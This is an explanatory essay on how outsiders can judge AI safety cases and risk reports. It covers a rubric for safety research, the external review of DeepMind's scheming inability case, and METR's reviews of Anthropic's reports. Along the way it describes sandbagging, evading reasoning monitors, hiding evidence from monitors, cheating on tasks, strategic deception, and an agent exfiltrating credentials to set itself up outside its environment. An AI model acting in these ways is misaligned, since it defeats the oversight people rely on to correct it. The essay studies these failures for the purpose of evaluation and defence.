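A safety case may also depend on published research, such as a paper showing that a certain kind of training brings out abilities a model doesn't normally show. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for safety research. Researchers should release enough material for others to examine, report their failures and conflicts of interest, and match their claims to their evidence. They should get independent verification, keep their data and code in usable form, and test their results with red teams. They should also keep a register of what they don't know, and tell decision-makers what their results do and don't support.

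A rater scores each principle 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met), using only the paper and the material it links to, and gives the lower score when unsure. The requirements grow with the stakes. Someone with an early idea has to do very little, but anyone who uses a result to justify deploying a model should normally meet all eight principles.

Navaie reports two small studies. In the first, a single rater checked ten alignment papers for five simpler markers. Nine papers discussed their limitations substantially, but none mentioned an independent replication or audit of its main finding, or an attempt by outsiders to break it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that mention such a check extends from zero to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field. This is probably right, though the method may undercount, because authors can't cite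 a replication published after their paper.

The second study applied the full rubric to eight influential papers, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model with a written set of principles. None of the eight is a safety case. One author did most of the scoring, and a second rater independently scored three of the papers on the rubric's eight principles. The two raters agreed on 20 of the 24 scores (83%), and Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79.

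### What kappa can and can't show

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The correction is necessary because two raters who both give mostly zeros will often agree even if neither has read the papers. The basic formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an invented example, two raters each give 62% of the items a 0, 30% a 1 and 8% a 2. If they gave these scores at random, they would agree with probability 0.62² + 0.30² + 0.08², or about 0.48. If they actually agree on 89 items out of 100, kappa is (0.89 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

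Navaie's 0.79 comes from a weighted version, in which a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between 0 and 1. It is also very uncertain, because even if the 24 scores were independent, agreement on 20 of them would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 64% to 93%. Navaie acknowledges that the scoring was in-house, so nobody knows yet whether outside scorers would agree as closely.

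Even a high kappa from a large study would show only that people can apply the rubric consistently. If a rubric gave M's developer full marks, a 2, for describing its red team and listing the attacks it tried, two raters could agree on a 2 even if the red team had missed the most obvious attack. To find out whether the rubric measures the right thing, someone has to compare its scores with something outside the rubric. Navaie proposes checking whether higher-scoring research replicates more often, and later running a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory.

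Agreement between raters would also not have exposed two slips in the paper, which a careful reader can find without technical training. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the table of average scores shows 0.75 for one group and 1 for two others. A 1 means strong internal checks without an outside one, so the underlying point may still hold. The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the list of principles, where it includes appointing devil's advocates and labelling speculation, but it is "decision relevance" in the rubric. That would count as equivocation on Barrett and colleagues' checklist.

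### Who could apply these criteria?

The table sorts a selection of the proposed criteria by what a reviewer would have to know to apply them.

| What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer checks | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | Key terms keep the same meaning throughout | Barrett and colleagues |
| Careful reading | An argument connects each claim to its evidence | Feakins and colleagues |
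| Careful reading | The company states how much risk it will accept | Stelling and colleagues |
| Careful reading | The authors report failures, funding and any special access they had | Navaie |
| Safety engineering or statistics | The developer has identified the hazards and controls them from development to retirement | Feakins and colleagues |
| Safety engineering or statistics | The remaining doubts are small enough to accept | Barrett and colleagues |
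| Safety engineering or statistics | The strength of each claim matches the measured support for it | Navaie |
| Machine learning | The proxy tasks are easy enough for a capable model to pass | Barrett and colleagues |
| Machine learning | The red team has a realistic picture of attackers and tests it systematically | Navaie |
| Machine learning | The training and filters meant to suppress dangerous abilities do so | Feakins and colleagues |

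Careful reading can catch serious faults in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues found that in the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer can send back a safety case with this fault without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

Many of the criteria belong lower in the table when the reviewer has to judge quality. For example, anyone can see whether a developer had a red team, but judging how good it was requires some knowledge of how people attack models. M's safety case could pass every check that needs only reading, and most that need statistics, but still be wrong because the developer's training failed to bring out what M can do.

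### Should developers publish risk reports instead?

Some people who want more outside scrutiny think safety cases are the wrong thing to ask for. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues this in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Like Leveson, he worries that someone who has to write a safety case will look for reasons to call the model safe. He also thinks the company would very likely go ahead even without a good safety case, so its staff would be under pressure to make a weak argument look strong.

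Greenblatt would prefer a risk report containing all the significant evidence about the dangers, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. The report would not have to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would review it, ask for more information where necessary, and say whether the company had redacted anything important.

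One reply, which Greenblatt sets out, is that the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A company that has to argue for safety and can't should naturally stop, but if critics have to find evidence of danger and can't, the natural conclusion is that the company may go on, and the company controls most of the evidence. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs on developers, but expects that they would respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would be enough to prompt strong action. A developer could still include a safety case in its risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

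Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is repeating an old complaint about bad safety cases. Safety engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. A document that only confirms a decision is the "paper safety" of the Nimrod case. Their reply defends the method but doesn't show that AI companies would follow it. A reviewer could look for signs that a company had followed it, such as a hazard log in which staff recorded serious dangers months before a launch decision.

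Outside critics may also correct some of the bias. Barrett and colleagues mention that external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One person involved credited this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

Risk reports need criteria too. Nobody can tell from a risk report alone whether it contains all the significant evidence, so reviewers would depend heavily on the access that Greenblatt wants them to have. METR has since graded Anthropic's risk reports with its own scheme.

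### Is it too early to demand rigour?

Another objection is about timing. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades, partly because nobody yet had examples of the most dangerous systems to study. Karnofsky therefore argues that companies should release rough safety practices early and improve them as they learn, as they do with their products. He expects critics to focus on how poorly these early practices are often explained and justified, and suggests that it might be more productive to ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve the main open questions.

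An outsider can check both of these things, which is an advantage, but frequent revisions may not be improvements. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, from August 2025, doesn't contain those thresholds.

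Feakins and colleagues also want documents that developers keep revising, but they don't think AI companies have to invent risk management by trial and error. A company could start a hazard log now, for example. They concede that many of the numerical methods from older industries may not work for AI, so Karnofsky may be right that some of the rigour has to come later.

Karnofsky was writing about company frameworks in 2024, and the case for patience weakens as models become more dangerous. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. It is reasonable to tolerate a vague framework while models can do little harm, but much harder to justify accepting a vague argument for releasing a model that could do a lot of harm.

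### Writing to the criteria

Once criteria are public, developers can tailor their safety cases to them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people target it. Military safety cases had this problem well before AI companies wrote any. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "compliance-only exercises" among the faults of military safety cases.

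Navaie suggests seven countermeasures. Auditors would check some work at random, and an independent team would try to reproduce or break important claims chosen by lottery. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files, so that others could detect later changes, and would keep a public channel for reporting errors. They would log whatever they withheld and why, include certain minimum details in every red-team report, and disclose any access to the model that outsiders don't have. Navaie admits that a company with enough money might still produce convincing documents with little substance.

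If a regulator keeps its criteria secret, a developer can't know what it has to show. With random checks, the criteria can be public as long as the developer can't predict which results the reviewer will examine. Suppose M's developer misreported 6 of its 60 test results. If a reviewer reran 20 tasks chosen at random, the sample would include at least one of the false results about 92% of the time. But if the developer had reported everything honestly but prompted M badly on all 60 tasks, rerunning them in the same way would only reproduce the low score.

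## What did outside safety engineers find in Google DeepMind's safety case?

Researchers had tried most of these criteria only on templates and invented examples. In April 2026 a team of outsiders published a review of a safety case that an AI company had written about one of its own models. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how they worked and what they found. (Barrett also led the 2025 study of the cyberattack template. Bloomfield is an author of the review, so the standard came from outside the AI industry, but not from outside the team.)

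### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the right aims, which would have been much harder. They argued that it could not cause severe harm even if its aims were wrong. This is an inability argument, like the one for M, and it has two branches:

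1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in.

DeepMind supported the first branch partly with an analogy to employees. It argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few to succeed. For the second branch, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by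 breaking the rules, but has to avoid getting caught in spot checks. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write, and the model must notice the limit and change the setting to finish the task.

If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks either one is safe, so the logic is valid. How much margin for error this gives DeepMind depends on whether the doubts about the two abilities are related. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. But a model that deliberately failed tests would make both sets of results unreliable, and in the worst case the reviewer should be only 80% sure.

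Barrett and colleagues also doubt that severe harm requires both abilities. A stealthy model with no awareness of its situation could still do damage if someone put the information it needed in its prompt. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommend that DeepMind argue the model lacks both abilities, which is harder to support. If the reviewer had the same unrelated doubts, they would be only 64% sure of this claim.

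### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four months of one person's work in total. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing. They had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the top claim before they started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers took these steps:

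1. They studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They worked out its purpose and scope, and checked its structure and logic.
4. They drew up a model of the system that the claim was about.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm, and developed four of them in detail.
6. Some of them weighed the test results, while others looked for counterexamples and read the sources that DeepMind had cited.
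7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the safety case.

To avoid groupthink, the reviewers worked alone before discussing their views. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe.

### What was DeepMind claiming?

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram of the argument is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning if it had the wrong aims. The abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable", and the text deals only with harm through scheming. Someone who read only the diagram might think the claim also covered criminals misusing the model.

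DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold before they could continue. They set it at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

It was also unclear which system the claim covered. DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself, but a model in use also has tools, memory, monitors and people who approve its work. The language model is one of eleven components in the reviewers' diagram of such a system. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If it meant all of Google, a model that misbehaved might be able to damage products with billions of users.

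DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors, within four months. During that time its engineers would be trying to make their models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings. Customers want these abilities, but the safety case relies on them being limited. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would show that the safety case no longer held.

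DeepMind described three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or the company's decisions. But it published no hazard log, no target for reducing the risk, and no estimate of the risk that remained. It listed several weaknesses in its argument but still expected the argument to hold in the near future, and it didn't explain why those weaknesses were acceptable.

### Does ordinary oversight prevent severe harm?

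DeepMind's analogy with employees relies on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, staff had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, so the harm happened without anyone having to hide anything.

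CrowdStrike's loss was severe by the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, though Knight Capital's was less than half that amount. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something "cannot" happen. An appendix also mentions the French bank Société Générale, without describing what happened. Its case may be the closest parallel to scheming, because the trader behind the bank's 2008 losses had deliberately hidden his bets.

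The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures are relevant to DeepMind's safety case, even though they were accidents and the safety case is about deliberate sabotage. If an honest mistake can get through a company's checks, so can sabotage that looks like one. DeepMind would have a better defence than pointing out this difference if it weakened the premise to say that ordinary oversight makes severe harm very unlikely, because a few famous disasters don't refute that claim.

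Even the weaker premise might not be enough for AI. Suppose a harmful change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through review and causing severe harm. An employee who tries once will almost certainly fail. If copies of a model make 10,000 independent attempts, they have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed attempts might expose the model first, but only if people recognise them as sabotage rather than ordinary bugs. DeepMind itself had noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm than humans.

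The reviewers also found that DeepMind's support for the first branch was weaker than described. For the premise about human oversight, DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples", but its paper contains only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has worked. For the claim that a model needs basic situational awareness, it cited "expert consensus", with two sources. One, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that a scheming model needs some awareness, but does not support any particular minimum. DeepMind did not mention that the other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it.

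The reviewers then looked for routes to severe harm that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in a supposedly closed environment but has given it powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access. The agent copies sensitive files and credentials to an outside computer and sets itself up there. It would need to be good at hacking and long-term planning, though stealth and situational awareness would help. If this is right, a model could fail all sixteen of DeepMind's tests and still cause severe harm. The reviewers call the scenario moderately plausible, a judgement rather than an estimate from data. It seems less speculative since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

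### How much did the tests show?

Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness.

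In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two each test something else, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up easily or is bad at using tools. Most of the tests run in a single session, so they would miss any awareness that a model builds up over weeks through its memory.

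The reviewers think two of the five stealth tests are useful. In one, the model has to hide the evidence after doing something it shouldn't. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor won't catch it. A model without much stealth would be expected to do poorly on both. In the customer-support test, bad planning would explain a poor result as well as weak stealth would.

The engineers are less consistent about the remaining two tests. In one appendix they write that the results reveal little about stealth, but in another they count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One of the tests measures how well a model can influence people's decisions, and current models influenced them undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

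Another problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with good situational awareness could realise that DeepMind was testing for this ability and hide it, so a low score might come from a harmless model or from one dangerous enough to fake the result. DeepMind acknowledged this problem but did nothing to rule it out. The reviewers say one of the main gaps is the lack of proof that the model was not sandbagging. Such proof may be too much to ask for, and they offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did sandbag. But DeepMind could at least have looked for hidden ability, for example by training the model on similar tasks, as M's developer did.

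Two of the reviewers compared how likely each result would be if DeepMind's claims were true and if they were false. They found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but called its outputs "not directly useful". They left numerical estimates out of the main text because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The grades are therefore also expert judgements. The reviewers give no rule for separating "weak" from "moderate", and another team might grade the same tests differently.

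### Counter-cases

A counter-case has claims, arguments and evidence, like a safety case, but its top claim is that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. It combines several defeaters into an argument that the developer can examine and answer. It doesn't have to show that the model will cause harm. The reviewers took the idea from a 2020 guide by Bloomfield and colleagues and developed the three most promising candidates from a longer list.

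**The tests cannot show that the model lacks the abilities.** The reviewers give six reasons, including sandbagging and the narrow range of tests, and any one of them would suffice if it were strong enough. They add that engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for a system that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, supporting that figure through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

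**DeepMind relies on human oversight that it has not described.** The safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or how they would shut the model down. Reviewers may trust AI too much, get tired of alerts, or have far more output than they can read. If the model helps write the monitoring software, DeepMind's oversight also depends partly on the model it is overseeing.

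**DeepMind offers evidence only about the product.** In aviation and nuclear power, companies also have to show that their organisation and procedures are sound. Product evidence alone is not enough when, for example, a developer updates a model many times between major releases, because tests of one version do not show that the next is safe. The reviewers also wanted evidence that commercial pressure could not override safety decisions.

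The third counter-case would succeed against almost any technical paper about a model, because such papers rarely describe how the company makes decisions. A determined team could probably write some counter-case against any safety case, so it's more informative to see whether the developer has a good answer. That takes at least one more round, and the reviewers describe their work as only a first response.

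### What did the reviewers need to know?

The table sorts ten of the findings by the knowledge they seem to require. The sorting is this reference's own.

| Knowledge needed | Finding |
|---|---|
| Close reading | DeepMind does not define "severe harm" |
| Close reading | The top claim is broader than the argument in the text |
| Close reading | The "threat modelling and examples" are a short paragraph of assertion |
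| Close reading | DeepMind cites a paper for one point and omits another that weakens its claim |
| Safety engineering | There is no hazard log, risk target or estimate of the remaining risk |
| Safety engineering | Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent a severe accident |
| Safety engineering | Tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a system this risky |
| Machine learning | Tools, memory and prompts may supply abilities that the model lacks by itself |
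| Machine learning | Eleven awareness tests amount to about three |
| Machine learning | Only two of the five stealth tests give good evidence about stealth |

The first four findings would be enough for a regulator to send the safety case back. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case themselves on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information. But DeepMind could fix all four problems without making Gemini any safer, by defining its terms, narrowing its claim and correcting its citations.

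The table probably also makes the first four problems look easier to spot than they were. A missing definition is harder to notice in a long technical paper than to recognise once someone has pointed it out. In their first individual readings, after about a week of study, the reviewers caught many of the problems they later developed in detail, but those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance caught the most. Some of the team were new to safety cases, but all had strong scientific and technical backgrounds. Nobody has shown that a careful lawyer or accountant would have found the same problems. A researcher could test this cheaply by giving lawyers and accountants the same paper and comparing their lists of doubts with the reviewers'.

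The outside engineers' appendix on the argument's logic lists twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. The other ten mostly concern the broad wording of the claim, the assumption that oversight works, and the difference between a model by itself and a model with tools and memory. DeepMind's staff may have known about some of these without publishing them.

One review also can't show that the method distinguishes good safety cases from bad ones. The reviewers call DeepMind's safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. If every current safety case would fail in similar ways, a regulator would learn little from seeing one fail. Testing the method would require several teams to review several safety cases of different quality, without knowing which were supposed to be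 good.

### Was it research, or part of a release decision?

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company cited it in the model card, but in the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the capability levels for misalignment are exploratory and "intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers still applied the standards they thought appropriate for a release decision. If the safety case was only research, it seems unfair to criticise it for lacking a hazard log or evidence about company governance. Undefined terms and weak citations would be faults in a research paper too.

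Outside testers found that Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. By November 2025 Google had used the argument to conclude that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. An earlier version of the model had solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google counted by then. There were still no formal criteria for accepting the risk. Because Google was relying on the argument this way, the reviewers' strict standard looks reasonable.

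Google published a new version of its framework in April 2026, six days before the date on the review. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from its own high-risk internal uses. The framework requires a safety case only at the higher, "critical" levels, and a model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable. So DeepMind doesn't have to write a safety case to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which is the kind of claim the reviewers examined.

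The published review does not include a reply from DeepMind. Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar, of the company's AGI safety team, do not mention the review in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the stealth and awareness tests still contribute to risk assessments. They also describe newer tests that use real situations from deployment to see whether a model will attempt sabotage. These newer tests address one of the reviewers' early doubts, that DeepMind had examined only whether its model could scheme and not whether it was inclined to.

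The inability argument has become harder to make since then. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 model is much more aware of when it is being tested, and it can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Google DeepMind now monitors Argon's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment and stops the model when necessary. This is the basis of a control argument, and a reviewer would need the details of oversight that were missing in 2025 to judge it.

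## What did METR find in Anthropic's risk reports?

Barrett and colleagues worked mostly from what DeepMind had published. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had more access to Anthropic. It read private documents and questioned staff before publishing reviews of the company's risk reports in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low but found faults in the argument. The May review is especially useful for deciding what outsiders can judge, because Anthropic's argument depended on a staff survey, and many people outside AI understand surveys.

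### How METR grades a report

METR assesses each main claim in a risk report on three criteria. Adequacy of information is whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, without leaving gaps it could easily have filled. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is realistic about how strong that reasoning is. Agreement is whether METR itself believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

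METR also grades each of its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusions. A significant issue makes some claim meaningfully less certain, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusions. A critical issue probably does affect those conclusions. METR has not yet found a critical issue in any of the three reports.

The scheme isn't wholly independent of the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists the same headings for outside reviewers to cover. METR had used these headings four months earlier, in a review that Anthropic arranged as practice for possible future obligations, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The headings are general enough to suit almost any technical report, whoever drafted them. The severity grades, which are not in the policy, influence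 the verdict more.

### A survey of sixteen staff

One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, deals with AI that automates research and development. Such a model could upset the balance of power between countries, or do enormous harm if it had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was very low. This is an inability argument, and it goes roughly like this:

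1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic's usual tests gave little support to the first step. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit that the tests' designer had set for ruling out a model equal to an entry-level researcher. On its face, that result counts against Anthropic's claim. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought progress had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in this.

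Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff and reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The participants said the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic got this result. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if all sixteen respondents had thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

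Five of the sixteen had at first chosen a higher answer. Three said that a replacement within three months was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up similarly with people whose answers implied less risk, though they could have misread the question too. METR worried that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

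One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still included them among those who didn't believe the model met the threshold. METR (2026) wrote in the post accompanying the review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not say.

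The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. At the top of the form, Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a stricter level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Sixteen is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen the sixteen at random and all of them had said no, up to 17% of its technical staff might still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to the staff's opinions, and the staff could all be wrong about the model.

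METR thought the surveyed staff might well be wrong. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It was especially doubtful that staff could predict what a model they had barely used might do with better elicitation. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or a space to enter any percentage.

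### Who could have made these objections?

METR's original review contains nine objections. The first two columns of the table come from METR, and the third is a judgement about who else could have raised each objection.

| Objection | METR's grade | Who could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | A survey methodologist |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Anyone who sees the responses |
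| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | A survey methodologist, though METR had trial data |
| Anthropic followed up with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | A survey methodologist |
| The title and wording may encourage low answers | Minor | A survey methodologist |
| Only sixteen people took part | Minor | Anyone |
| Staff considered "modest" scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic left out the word | Minor | Anyone who compares the form with the report |
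| Anthropic doesn't argue that AI research gives early warning for other fields | Significant | A close reader |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant | A close reader, or an AI researcher |

Seven of the nine points are about the survey, and a professional survey designer could have made them without knowing how a language model works.

Even a non-specialist could find evidence for the last objection in Anthropic's own text. The company describes the dangerous ability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. It then argues only that Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research, but concludes that the model falls short of the whole description. Anthropic needed an argument about acceleration as well, because the median participant thought the model had raised their productivity by 100%.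 That figure doesn't necessarily mean research was going twice as fast, since researchers also have to wait for computers and experiments.

METR did not settle this objection, however. It thought that AI research probably does give early warning for other fields, but it did not investigate this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

A survey methodologist would also have needed access to the form and the missing answer, which were not public. The sample size, the 50% threshold and the five original answers were public, though not all in the same document. A law could give reviewers the right to see unpublished material, which is much easier than giving them ten years' experience of training models.

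### A true conclusion and an adequate argument

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic had not given adequate evidence for that conclusion. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the public having used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

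An argument can reach a true conclusion without justifying it. If the developer of M, the imaginary model, tossed a coin to decide whether M was harmless, the result might be correct, but the developer still shouldn't be allowed to use that method again.

The months of public use deserve some suspicion, since people also trusted the Nimrod because it had flown for so long. The evidence is stronger here because Anthropic's claim was about ability. Many people would like to automate their research, and some would have announced it if they had succeeded. But public use is weaker evidence of what a company or government could do in private with better tools.

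A regulator could therefore let people keep using Opus 4.6 and still reject Anthropic's argument. It should record which outside evidence persuaded it, so that others can check that evidence and notice when it no longer applies. It should also tell Anthropic not to rely on the same kind of survey for the next model. METR's agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview.

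The decision to release a model comes before there are months of public use to examine. A regulator at that point with only Anthropic's evidence and a presumption that the model is unsafe would have to refuse or ask for more evidence. METR says that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information.

Conversely, M's developer might write an excellent safety case, and then in the fourth month someone might invent a tool that makes M dangerous. The regulator should act on the danger at once, however good the safety case was. It should also find out which sub-claim failed, but it needn't conclude that the developer or the reviewer was careless.

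METR's severity grades blur this distinction because they depend on whether a fault changes METR's view of the conclusion. METR says it would have called some of the issues critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough additional evidence. The faults in the survey therefore got a milder grade because of facts that were not in Anthropic's report. A regulator could avoid this by grading an argument twice, first on the developer's evidence alone and then on all the available evidence.

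### When did METR need to know about AI?

The March review required much more technical knowledge. It concerned sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 using simulated scenarios, monitoring and studies of the model's inner workings, and had found no evidence of such goals.

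In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the main disagreement is about how sensitive this assessment was, meaning how likely it was to find dangerous goals if the model had them. Any reader could ask that, just as anyone could ask how often a test of M would miss a capable model. METR's reasons for doubting the answer came from knowing how models behave:

- **Recognising tests.** Anthropic had generated many fresh scenarios so that the model wouldn't meet familiar ones. METR expected that models could tell these were artificial too, and wanted to know how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour.
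- **Missed misbehaviour.** The assessment had failed to catch some less serious misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor Opus 4.5. (It warned that it had not tested the two in the same way.) An assessment that misses small things may also miss worse ones.
- **Hidden reasoning.** In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring even when they did not write out their reasoning first. METR thought that Opus 4.6 would probably manage it too.

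METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, again partly because the public had used the model for some weeks without a major incident.

A survey methodologist could not have made most of these findings. To count the cheating, METR had to run the model on difficult programming tasks and recognise when it cheated. But any careful reader could have raised one of the minor objections, that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim. This objection matches the Ministry of Defence's point about counter-evidence.

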